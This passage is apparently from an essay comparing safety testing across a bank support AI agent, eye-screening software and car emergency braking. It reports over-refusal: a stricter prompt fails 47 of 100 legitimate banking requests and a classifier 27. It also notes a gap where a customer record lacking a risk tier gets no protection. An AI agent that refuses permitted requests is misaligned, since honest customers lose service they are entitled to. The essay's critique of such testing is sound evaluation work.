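In the second test, both fixes scored 0% on the negative cases, so only the positive cases showed a difference between them. Out of 100 legitimate requests, the stricter prompt would fail 47 and the classifier 27. A team that tested only for forbidden behaviour would probably have chosen the prompt, because it is cheaper and looks just as safe.

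The 27% failure rate on legitimate requests deserves more attention than Microsoft gives it. The classifier didn't make it worse, but the agent was failing more than a quarter of these requests before the classifier was added and still does. Few banks would accept an assistant that fails one honest customer in four, so the agent should have to meet a pass mark as well as match the original version.

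Zero failures in 72 independent cases would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 4%, and that rate could be higher if only some of the 72 prompts invited forbidden behaviour. For the rule in code, the number of cases matters less than the data the rule depends on. It reads a field called "risk tier", and Microsoft's published code treats a record without that field as an ordinary customer. If a future service leaves the field out, its VIP records will have no protection, just as the loan records had none before. The test needs a negative case in which a sensitive customer's risk tier is missing.

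The customer support tests also need a positive case for a customer with a sensitive record whose authorisation the agent has verified. The printed part of the rule blocks the agent from reading any sensitive record and refers the customer to a separate portal. The full rule may make an exception for verified customers, and a test would show whether it does.

Microsoft's ASSERT records every step the agent takes, including its calls to other software, which is a strength the medical trials couldn't match. The order of those steps determines whether the agent broke the first requirement, because it must verify the authorisation before it opens the record.

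### Who chooses the negative cases and who pays for withholding

| | Who sets the negative cases | How many | Who bears the cost when the system wrongly withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Nobody, as they come from bad photographs | None planned in the IDx-DR trial, about 210 in the German study | The patient, and the specialist who sees them |
| Emergency braking | The regulator, with further cases from the maker | Two scenes in the US standard | The person in front of the car |
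| Bank support | The developer, with software that writes the cases | An unstated share of 72 and of 120 | The customer |

In all three fields, wrongly withholding an output mainly harms people other than the company that sets the threshold. In eye screening, the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If the maker pays for a wrong diagnosis but not for a patient's wasted journey, it has a reason to reject doubtful photographs. Rejecting them may be the right medical choice, but the clinic should check for wrong rejections by using readable photographs of the patients who are hardest to photograph.

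Withholding output is the safe choice for an invoice reader or an eye-screening system, because a person can take over. But a car about to hit a pedestrian has no time to hand over to anyone, so failing to brake can be the worst outcome. A regulator therefore tests mostly that the car brakes and adds only a few scenes in which it must not. Those scenes are too few to measure how often false braking happens, so makers also need long recorded drives, with sample size measured by distance driven.

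The source of the negative cases also affects which failures a test can find. Bad photographs from a real clinic are realistic, but a short trial may contain few of them, and their labels are uncertain without a second opinion. A regulator uses the same scenes for every product, and a maker can tune a car to pass them. Enough conversations can be generated to cover every service a bank offers, but they contain only the kinds of pressure that the generator can produce. The bank could add transcripts of real attempts to talk its staff into breaking the rules, and the clinic could keep rejected photographs for specialists to label.
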